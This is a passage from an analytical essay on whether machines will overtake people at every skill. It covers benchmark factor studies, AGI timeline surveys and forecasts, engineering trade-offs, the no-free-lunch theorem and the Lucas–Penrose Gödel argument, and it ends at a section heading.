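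In *One Capability or Many?*, the most careful of the recent studies, Zhu (2026) fixed his hypotheses before the analysis and reported the ones that failed. He used complete scores for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service for a bank, and the others cover academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79 (where 1 would mean that they ranked the models identically), and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation. The work benchmarks did not form a separate factor. When Zhu held back a work benchmark, a plain average of the other scores predicted about 77 per cent of the variation in it, and a three-factor model raised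 this to 81 per cent.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and built a scale on which each model has only one number. They gave each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *α*_b, and assumed that

score = σ(*α*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50 per cent. The expected score rises towards 100 as the model's capability grows, and the slope sets how fast. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. They acknowledge that the assumption that one number captures a model's abilities is false, and they point to exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than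 predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Still, the approximation was good enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adopted the method for its Capabilities Index, which it now computes from 41 benchmarks.

### Why the single factor may be too large

These percentages probably overstate how closely the skills are linked. Among children aged four to sixteen, vocabulary correlates strongly with shoe size because both increase with age. A sample of AI models from different years has the same problem. Newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will rank most pairs of models in the same order. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings from pairs of benchmarks, but warned that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates will tend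 to correlate for this reason.

Zhu tried to correct for it by subtracting from each score the part that a model's release date predicted. The leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of the fall is very uncertain, since his 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concluded from an older set of models that the dominant factor largely reflected the models' size. When he removed the effect of size, Zhu reports, the average correlation between tests dropped substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, but remained far from zero.

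A forecaster may have reason not to remove the effect of time. Removing it helps a buyer who is choosing between two models released in the same month and wants to know whether one is better at everything. But someone asking when machines will overtake people wants to know whether skills improve together over time, and the uncorrected figures are closer to measuring that. Even so, a common upward trend could have many separate causes, and it need not continue at the same rate for every skill.

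The choice of benchmarks also inflates the factor. Krakauer notes that companies train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and then optimise them for well-known benchmarks, which pushes the scores up together. In his figures, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. On a set of four benchmarks, it peaked at 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 per cent after "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in September 2024. The 64 per cent figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

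The leading component seems to explain less of the variation in scores when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* drew on the data behind the index, and its benchmarks included computer use, video and a factory-building game. The leading component accounted for only about half of the variation, though the researchers had to estimate many missing scores. The second component, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at long computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the researchers named it "Claudiness".

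Studies disagree about how many factors there are. A 2023 analysis of 29 language models found three, while Ilić and Gignac emphasised one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to sets of tests too narrow to cover the relevant abilities. A wider selection might reveal other factors. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, one factor accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation among 83 models across six creative domains. A common factor remained after the researchers removed what a test of reasoning by analogy could predict. This suggests that creativity is partly separate from reasoning, although a single reasoning test is weak evidence for that.

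Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but customers want all of them and developers can pay for all of them. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic has concentrated on long coding tasks and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. The heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent world.

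In the deep world, machines would improve even at skills nobody thought to train. In the contingent world, they would improve only where somebody pays, so people might keep their last lead, at some unprofitable skill, for decades. That lead would last only until somebody decided the skill was worth the expense.

### Why linked skills can still fall years apart

Even a perfect general factor would not make machines overtake people at every skill at the same time. The studies above compare models with other models, but when machines overtake people at a skill also depends on how good people are at it.

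Ho and colleagues' formula makes this easy to see. Suppose people score *h* on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model overtakes them when its capability exceeds

*D*_b + (1/*α*_b) × ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)).

Two hypothetical benchmarks have the same difficulty, 2, and the same slope, 1, so a model of a given capability gets the same score on both. People score 50 per cent on the first and 95 per cent on the second. Machines therefore overtake people at a capability of 2.0 on the first benchmark, but only at 4.9 on the second. Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best models was rising by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, machines would overtake people on the second benchmark more than five years after they did on the first.

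A strong general factor therefore links the dates when machines overtake humans on each skill, without making them equal. If progress is slower than expected, all the dates move later. Humans will keep their lead longest on the skill with the highest threshold, and adding a thousand skills with lower thresholds would not extend it. The number of skills therefore matters less with a general factor than it did in the exponential example.

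Haznitrama and colleagues give a reason to expect some high thresholds. Besides the general factor, they found that models from 2025 struggled with simple visual puzzles. In one test, a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens without searching the same empty box twice. Several models scored near zero on the hard version when shown only images, although they could look back at all their earlier moves. Eleven human volunteers, working from memory, averaged 0.88 out of 1. Adding a written description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, so the obstacle seems to have been reading the picture. This weakness was hard to predict from the high average correlation among ordinary benchmarks.

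The correlation evidence is weakest for skills that no benchmark measures. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that models are far better at "clean" tasks, which have a clear goal and a quick check on success, than at "messy" ones such as running a shop. A developer can let a model attempt a clean task thousands of times and reinforce whatever works, but a shopkeeper may not learn for months, if ever, whether a decision was right. Wiblin says that models were improving at both kinds of task, but that no existing measure could show whether the gap was narrowing. Clean tasks also make the most convenient benchmarks, so the skills most likely to lag behind are underrepresented in the data, and none of the factor analyses covers plumbing or nursing.

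### The survey of AI researchers

Forecasters can take account of skills that benchmarks miss, although their dates rest on judgment. The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), reports answers collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when it would be feasible for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the paper calls "high-level machine intelligence". Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

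This definition comes close to describing the end of all human leads, and it counts cost as well as quality. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. They also asked only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them. A respondent could therefore answer 2047 and still believe that people will always serve on juries.

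A second group answered almost the same question about jobs. An occupation counted as "fully automatable" when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, with the same exception. The 50 per cent date for all occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for all tasks. This gap is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that were better at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

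Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the two groups' answers differ, but they mention differences between the questions. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second group first gave dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then thought of an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and only then gave a date for all occupations.

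One possible explanation is that the date for "every task" depends on the last task machines master, which can come long after most others. In the example with a hundred skills, machines match half of them within about three and a half years, but the last one takes 26. Someone who hears "every task" and pictures an ordinary task will name a date that is much too early. Someone who has just picked out a job that is especially hard to automate is thinking about the last task, which is what both questions ask about. If this conjecture is right, 2116 was the better guide to what researchers believed in 2023 about the last human lead, though that belief may be wrong.

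The dates also depended on whether respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, or given years and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, those asked for years put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2047 estimate is therefore imprecise, since a change of format can double the number of years.

The survey also gives almost no information about *q*. Respondents gave three years and a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. A gamma curve always rises towards 100 per cent, so a respondent who thought machines had a one in five chance of never mastering some task would appear in the results as expecting them to master it very late.

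### Later forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, economists and people in industry and policy. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey about AGI conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In that survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The human standard was fixed at 2025 performance so that better tools could not keep raising it.

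The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047. These dates all assume that the panel agrees before 2100. If the experts' median answers are treated as one person's view, the overall chance is 40 per cent by 2050 (80 per cent of one half) and 60 per cent by 2065, so the date at which AGI becomes as likely as not falls between those years.

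The remaining 20 per cent covers both "after 2100" and "never", so it includes the possibility of a permanent human lead, which the gamma curves ruled out. The definition also allows people to keep many leads. If a lawyer's job had 50 equally important tasks, machines could meet the definition while people remained better at five of them, and without doing any physical work. In the example of a hundred skills, machines reached 90 after 11 years and all 100 after 26, so a forecast for 90 per cent of tasks can be much too early for the whole list.

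Some evidence suggests that the panel's dates are too late. The panel also forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes with 80 per cent success. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These comparisons cover short-term progress, much of it on clean tasks, so they are weaker evidence about the date of the last crossing.

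Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI soon, but neither defines it as machines leading on every dimension. In an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave those odds for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. Demis Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Neither forecast requires machines to do physical work such as bricklaying, and people could still be better at many things after minimal AGI arrived.

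The AI Futures Project made the boldest of these forecasts in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes its members as saying that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* had put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did. The biggest reason for the change since then was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Mowshowitz thinks the group has moved in the right direction but a little too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half.

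| Forecast | What machines must do | What people could still lead at | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks (2023) | Every task, better and more cheaply | Tasks where being human is itself an advantage | 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations (2023) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Work where being human is itself an advantage | 50% by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each office occupation | Up to 10% of those tasks, and physical work | 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens |
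| AI Futures Project, quoted by Mowshowitz (November 2026) | All white-collar work | Physical work, and perhaps a few cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, reported by The Decoder | The cognitive tasks most people typically do | Exceptional intellectual work, and physical work | 50% by 2028 |

The earliest dates in the table are for the definitions that leave the most for people to do. Only the 2023 survey covered physical work, and its respondents had not seen the past three years of progress. A new survey with the same two questions would probably produce earlier dates, but the gap between the dates for the two questions might well be similar.

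The AI Futures Project's forecast also relies on a link between skills that benchmark scores cannot capture. Machines that overtook people at AI research could speed up progress on all other skills. In the exponential example, suppose fifty skills remain when machines take the lead in AI research, and the average wait for each then falls from five years to one. The expected wait for the last crossing drops from about 22 years to four and a half. Progress might speed up much less on skills that require building and testing robots than on skills that need only software. If machines can never master some skill, faster research would not shorten the wait for it.

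## Whether trade-offs stop a machine from being good at everything

Engineering trade-offs are one of the two supports for Kelly's argument from many dimensions. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he writes on The Technium. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none very well. He expects specialised agents to beat it at each job.

A trade-off would give people a lasting lead only if it kept machines below the human level. Suppose a designer has a fixed number of points to divide among the three skills in the invented table (arithmetic, grasping objects and judging character), and a person scores 5 at each. With 18 points, the designer can build a machine that scores 6 at each skill. A specialist with 10 points in arithmetic would beat this machine at arithmetic, as Kelly predicts, but the general machine would still beat the person at all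 three skills. With 9 points, a general machine would score 3 at each skill and lose to the person at all three. A single machine therefore needs more than 15 points to surpass the person at everything.

Machines as a group need far fewer points each. With 9 points per machine, the designer could build three specialists, each scoring 9 at one skill and 0 at the others, and the person would lead at nothing. The person is sure to beat the whole group at something only if the limit is below 5 points per machine, because then even a machine built for a single skill falls short. Kelly's maxim gives no reason to expect such a low limit. If specialists beat generalists, someone who can cook, drive and do sums should expect to lose at each to a machine built for it.

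### The no-free-lunch theorem

Writers who want a firmer basis for the maxim often cite a theorem from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns methods of searching a finite set of options for a good one. A problem is a function *f* that gives each option one of finitely many values. A method can discover a value only by evaluating that option, and it uses the results so far to choose which untried option to evaluate next. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be any two methods, *m* the number of options evaluated, and *d* a list of values in the order in which a method finds them. Then

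Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. Any measure of success that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for both methods. Across all possible problems, a method that climbs towards higher values finds the maximum no faster than one that descends, and neither beats picking options at random.

The smallest interesting case has two options, A and B, each worth 0 or 1. There are four possible problems.

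| Problem | Value of A | Value of B | Values found, A first | Values found, B first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last two columns contain the same four lists in different orders. If the aim is to find a 1 on the first attempt, checking A first succeeds on problems 3 and 4, and checking B first succeeds on problems 2 and 4. Checking A first therefore gains on problem 3 exactly what it loses on problem 2.

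Prediction fails in the same way. Someone who has seen A and must guess B could guess the same value, which is right for problems 1 and 4, or the opposite value, which is right for 2 and 3. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the general result that every learner, averaged over all problems of sorting things into two classes, gets 50 per cent of the cases it has not seen right.

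The theorem applies to people's methods too, so it doesn't favour them over machines. If every possible problem were equally likely, an experienced doctor's diagnoses would be no better than a coin toss, and people would have no skills for machines to match. People do have skills, so the problems they face must be more orderly than that.

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that all search methods perform equally if and only if any two problems that contain the same values in a different arrangement are equally likely. In the table, only problems 2 and 3 are related in this way. If problem 3 came up 40 per cent of the time, problem 2 came up 10 per cent and the others 25 per cent each, checking A first would find a 1 immediately in 65 per cent of cases, and checking B first in only 35 per cent.

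It is harder to say how much order a general method can exploit. Everitt and colleagues proved that some methods beat random search, but not by much, if one assumes only that a computer program generated the problem and that simpler problems are more likely. Goldblum and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained networks designed for recognising images on tables of real data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and the networks still learned patterns that held for new cases. They infer that very different problems share much of their structure, and that one learner biased towards simple patterns can handle many of them. The two results are compatible, since real data may be more orderly than the output of a randomly chosen program. Either way, a machine can exploit the same order that people do.

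The theorem also compares methods after equal numbers of evaluations, and Wolpert and Macready say that measures such as running time are outside its scope. If a machine can check both A and B in the time a person takes to check one, the machine finds a 1 in three of the four problems and the person in two, so a faster searcher can do better even when the problems follow no pattern.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) discusses a version of the no-free-lunch result that does not average over problems, so it applies even if the world is orderly. For every learner, there is some task at which it fails and another learner succeeds. But the other learner may also be a machine, and the task may be one that nobody has wanted done. Humans would keep a lead only if there were a task at which every machine fails and a person succeeds.

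The most prominent recent argument for specialised AI also uses the no-free-lunch theorem but reaches a different conclusion from Kelly's. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They consider people specialists too, adapted to surviving in the physical world, and say that even the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess by computer standards. They propose aiming for AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do.

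LeCun had already called general intelligence an illusion, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly disagreed. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real learners have little time, memory or data. The two sides mostly disagree about what "general" means, and people have no guaranteed lead over machines on either view.

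### Limits on brains

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, defends a looser "No Free Lunch principle" in a 2017 essay, now on his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He doesn't rely on the theorem itself because it ignores how likely each problem is. He argues instead from evolution that no organism could be the fittest in every environment, since it would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks minds are similar, and that adapting a brain or a network to one task makes it worse at others.

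Hoel concludes that no single system can perform all functions perfectly. People can't either, so a machine could surpass them and still be far from perfect. One reader compared this to speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but machines well below that limit are still very fast by human standards. Hoel has since added a note saying that individual AI agents now do well at several tasks and that he expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime. He still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

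Biologists have found more specific limits on the brain. The adult brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 to 25 per cent of its energy, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. The share is higher in children. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that the brain uses about 66 per cent of the body's resting energy at age four or five, when children gain weight most slowly. In the paper's own sample of 42 children, blood flow to the brain peaked at about 5.6 years and body mass index was lowest at 4.9. The similar timing suggests that the brain and the body compete for energy, though children with more blood flow to the brain than others of their age were not thinner.

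Skull size is the other familiar limit, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. According to a long-standing hypothesis, this is why human brains do much of their growing after birth, which leaves infants helpless for a long time. *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* (Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) found that humans have the tightest fit of any living ape. The fit is even tighter in squirrel monkeys and bushbabies, so the problem is not unique to large-brained animals.

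There may also be trade-offs between mental abilities. *Why Aren't We Smarter Already* points out that drugs meant to improve thinking often help up to a certain dose and impair it beyond that, and that enhancement can have side effects. One would expect this if evolution had already balanced competing demands.

These constraints help explain why people are not cleverer, but computers are not limited by the size of a pelvis or a body's need for food. A 20-megawatt data centre uses as much power as a million brains, although more power does not necessarily mean more ability, and brains use theirs very efficiently. In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, the blogger Kaura accepts that machines must eventually face trade-offs but sees no reason why these should begin at the human level, since evolution selected brains for reproduction,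 while designers select machines for useful thinking. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg gave similar reasons in 2009 why people could improve on their evolved brains. As the EA Forum's *evolution heuristic* summarises them, circumstances may have changed since a trait evolved, evolution may have favoured something other than what people value, and technology can make changes that natural selection could not.

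Kaura also argues that mental abilities tend to rise together across people, which would be odd if each came at the expense of the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Households with big houses tend to have big cars too, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because incomes vary more than tastes do. The positive correlations that Zhu found between AI benchmarks could hide trade-offs in the same way, if newer models simply have more computing power and data to divide among their skills. With enough of that growth, machines can still surpass people despite the trade-offs. In the example with three skills, raising a general machine's points from 9 to 18 takes it from losing at every skill to winning at every skill, even though the trade-off is just as strong.

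### Building a system out of specialists

Engineers can also avoid much of the trade-off by combining machines. A program called a *router* reads each request and forwards it to the model expected to handle it best. In *tool calling*, a language model sends a request to another program, such as a calculator or a chess engine, and continues once it has the answer. A *mixture of experts* does the routing inside one network. For each small piece of text, one component scores a set of sub-networks, the "experts", and only the highest-scoring one or few run. Training determines what each expert handles, so an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry.

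Goldfeder and colleagues regard mixtures of experts as evidence for specialisation. They doubt that one AI could fold both proteins and laundry as well as separate specialists, but they make an exception for a system that routes work among specialised parts. This exception greatly weakens Kelly's maxim. If such a system counts as one machine, then one machine can be nearly as good as every specialist. Kelly may still be right about any "one entity" if the system counts as many machines, but the distinction makes no practical difference to a customer who gets excellent work from it.

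A system of this kind still has to choose well. Suppose the right specialist succeeds at a task with probability *s*, a wrong one succeeds with probability *w*, and the router picks the right one with probability *r*. The system then succeeds with probability

*rs* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

Suppose a system sends each request to a specialist, and its router chooses the right one with probability *r*. The system succeeds with probability *s* when the router chooses correctly and *w* when it doesn't. If people succeed with probability *h*, the system beats them only when *r* is greater than (*h* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*). If *s* is 0.95, *w* is 0.40 and *h* is 0.90, the router must choose correctly at least 91 per cent of the time. If it is right only 80 per cent of the time, the system's success rate falls to 0.84, which is lower than people's even though a better specialist was available for every request.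 Routing errors also accumulate over long jobs. A router that chooses correctly with probability 0.98 at each step gets all the steps of a ten-step job right only 82 per cent of the time.

Choosing can be cheap when the answers are easy to check. Goldblum and colleagues found that a program which tests many learning methods on held-out examples and keeps the best one is seldom misled by lucky scores. A standard bound that they quote shows why. With probability 1 − *δ*, the true error rate of the chosen method exceeds its measured error rate by no more than

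√((ln *k* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*),

where *k* is the number of methods tested and *n* the number of examples. For 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 1.6 percentage points with ten methods and only 2.2 with a thousand. But somebody must supply 10,000 examples with known answers. That is easy for arithmetic and very hard for messy tasks such as running a shop.

The other limit is cost. A specialist machine that costs two million dollars to build and saves one dollar per use must be used two million times to pay for itself. Skills that are needed fewer times than that could stay with people, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

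### When training for one skill harms another

Engineers regularly meet trade-offs inside a single network. Goldfeder and colleagues describe *negative transfer*, in which training on one task makes a model worse at another because the two compete for the same internal numbers. For example, a toy network with one adjustable number *x* might have an error of (*x* − 1)² on the first task and (*x* + 1)² on the second. Training on the first task alone moves *x* to 1, where the first error is 0 and the second is 4. Training on both equally leaves *x* at 0, with an error of 1 on each. A larger network with a separate number for each task, and a switch between them, can bring both errors to zero, so the negative transfer in this example comes from a shortage of capacity.

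When OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the model got worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in text like that used in its original training reduced these declines a good deal but did not eliminate them. The "Claudiness" of Anthropic's models is weaker evidence of a trade-off, because it compares Claude with other models and does not show that training on one skill damaged the others.

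Over longer periods, general methods have tended to replace specialized ones. Goldblum and colleagues describe how engineers once built separate techniques by hand for jobs such as finding topics in documents or outlines in images, then replaced them with a few types of neural network, and later with a single type, the transformer. General models have also overtaken specialized versions of earlier models. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave a version of its o1 model extra training in coding and added hand-designed rules for choosing which answers to submit. Its later general model o3 scored higher on the same problems without those rules.

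Goldfeder and colleagues, by contrast, cite AlphaFold, whose designers made dramatic progress by concentrating on protein shapes. They accept that methods that use more computation tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject, but they expect a system that concentrates on one subject to keep an edge. The OpenAI comparison does not refute them, because o3 was a newer model, and a programming specialist built with the same resources might have beaten it. Specialists may well keep beating general machines of the same generation. But people do not improve much from year to year, so a general machine can still overtake them even if it trails the newest specialist machine.

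Even when training damages a skill, people regain the lead only if the machine's performance falls below theirs. A model that drops from 98 to 93 per cent on a test where people score 90 still beats them. If it drops to 85, its developer can keep the old version for that kind of work, though running two models costs more than running one.

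## Abilities said to be impossible for machines

Trade-offs make it harder to build a machine that is good at everything, but humans will keep a permanent lead only if there is some skill that no machine can ever match. The candidates writers have proposed are mathematical insight, conversation and social life, thought that depends on living tissue, and work that draws on first-hand experience.

### The Gödel argument

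In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that people can recognise mathematical truths that machines cannot prove. He relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems. A formal system has starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.

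For any formal system F that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had proved G. That would contradict G, so F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

Lucas's argument has four steps.

1. A machine follows definite rules from definite starting points, so some formal system F describes everything it can prove.
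2. If F is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, the machine can never prove F's Gödel sentence, G.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, and no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could add the machine's Gödel sentence, G, to its axioms, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence. A machine that kept adding Gödel sentences by a rule would have one too. Lucas compares this to counting: for every number there is a larger one, though no number is larger than all the others.

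His comparison also shows why the argument, even if every step were right, would not give people a permanent lead. The argument shows at most that each machine cannot prove some truth, which a different machine with G among its axioms can prove in one line. People would lead machines as a class only if they could recognise a truth that no machine could prove. Alan Turing had already made a similar objection in 1950, writing that a person could triumph over only one machine at a time. Lucas accepted this but thought it irrelevant, because he wanted to show that no single machine is equivalent to a mind. He even called the question that defeats the machine rather trivial.

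### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Most critics reject the third step. Gödel proved only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F itself can prove that conditional statement. To do better than the machine, a person must also know that F is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, this reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, and there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail.

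People can judge whether some simple systems are consistent but have no method that works for every system. Early set theory seemed obviously correct to mathematicians until they derived a contradiction from it. A system that captured all of someone's mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as a brain.

Gödel's second theorem makes Lucas's position even harder to defend. A consistent system of this kind cannot prove the formula that expresses its own consistency. If human reasoning followed such a system, people could not prove that they were consistent. They do seem unable to prove this, just as they would be if they were machines.

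Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, yet people don't assert just anything. He also thought that a mind could argue informally for its own consistency, and had to assume it in order to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* replies that people may have to assume they are consistent and still be wrong. Mathematicians can step outside arithmetic to study it, but it is unclear how anyone could step outside their own mind. In some systems of logic, a contradiction also doesn't imply everything, so a person might have a hidden contradiction without being willing to assert just anything.

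The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded more cautiously in 1967 that a person may be a machine but be unable to find out which one. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and computers, could help construct the Gödel sentence. They could help with a long construction, but they would have the same difficulty showing that the system was consistent.

C. H. Whiteley pointed out in 1962 that people have a similar limit. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so consistently.

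### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the Gödel argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found two versions of it in the second book. In the first version, people know their mathematical reasoning is sound, meaning it yields only truths. If they also knew that a formal system F captured their reasoning, they would know that F was sound and that its Gödel sentence, which F cannot prove, was true.

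Chalmers answers that people could not discover by reflection alone which system they are. They might learn it from brain scans, but F could use the same scans as extra evidence. Penrose also assumes that people could check F's axioms and rules one at a time. But a simulation of a whole brain would be a vast calculation that need not contain any rules simple enough to check.

Chalmers takes the second version more seriously. Penrose supposes "I am F" and adds that supposition to F, which gives a larger system, F′. Because I know that I am sound, I know that if the supposition is true, F′ is sound and its Gödel sentence is true. But under the supposition I am reasoning with F′, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concludes that I am not F.

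Chalmers attributes the contradiction to a different assumption, that a reasoner can be certain of its own consistency. His proof adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb, as Daryl McCullough suggested. Suppose a woman can tell what she believes, makes ordinary inferences and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S".

- If she believed S, she would notice that she believed it. She would also believe that she did not, because that is what S means, so her beliefs would be inconsistent.
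- She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S.
- That conclusion is S itself. She now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent after all.

This proof holds whether or not the woman is a machine. Any reasoner of this kind contradicts itself if it is certain of its own consistency, and Penrose's argument requires that certainty.

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole-number equations that nobody can ever solve. He believed the mind surpasses every machine, but recognised that his theorems did not rule out the alternative.

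In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), the logician Sergei Artemov raises a different objection to the argument. Gödel's second theorem concerns a single formula, which states that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov instead gives a procedure that takes any particular number and builds a proof, within arithmetic, that this number is not such a code. He also proves, within arithmetic, that the procedure always works. In his view, this is what the mathematician David Hilbert originally meant by proving consistency, and it refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument.

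If Artemov is right about the meaning of consistency, Lucas was wrong to say that a consistent machine could never conclude that it was consistent. But Artemov accepts Gödel's theorems, so arithmetic cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas could still point to that sentence. Putnam's reply is a stronger objection because it challenges the claim that people can do better than machines. To answer it, a defender of Lucas would have to show that people can recognise the consistency of any consistent system, including one that describes their own reasoning, and nobody has shown this.

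### What AI proved in 2026

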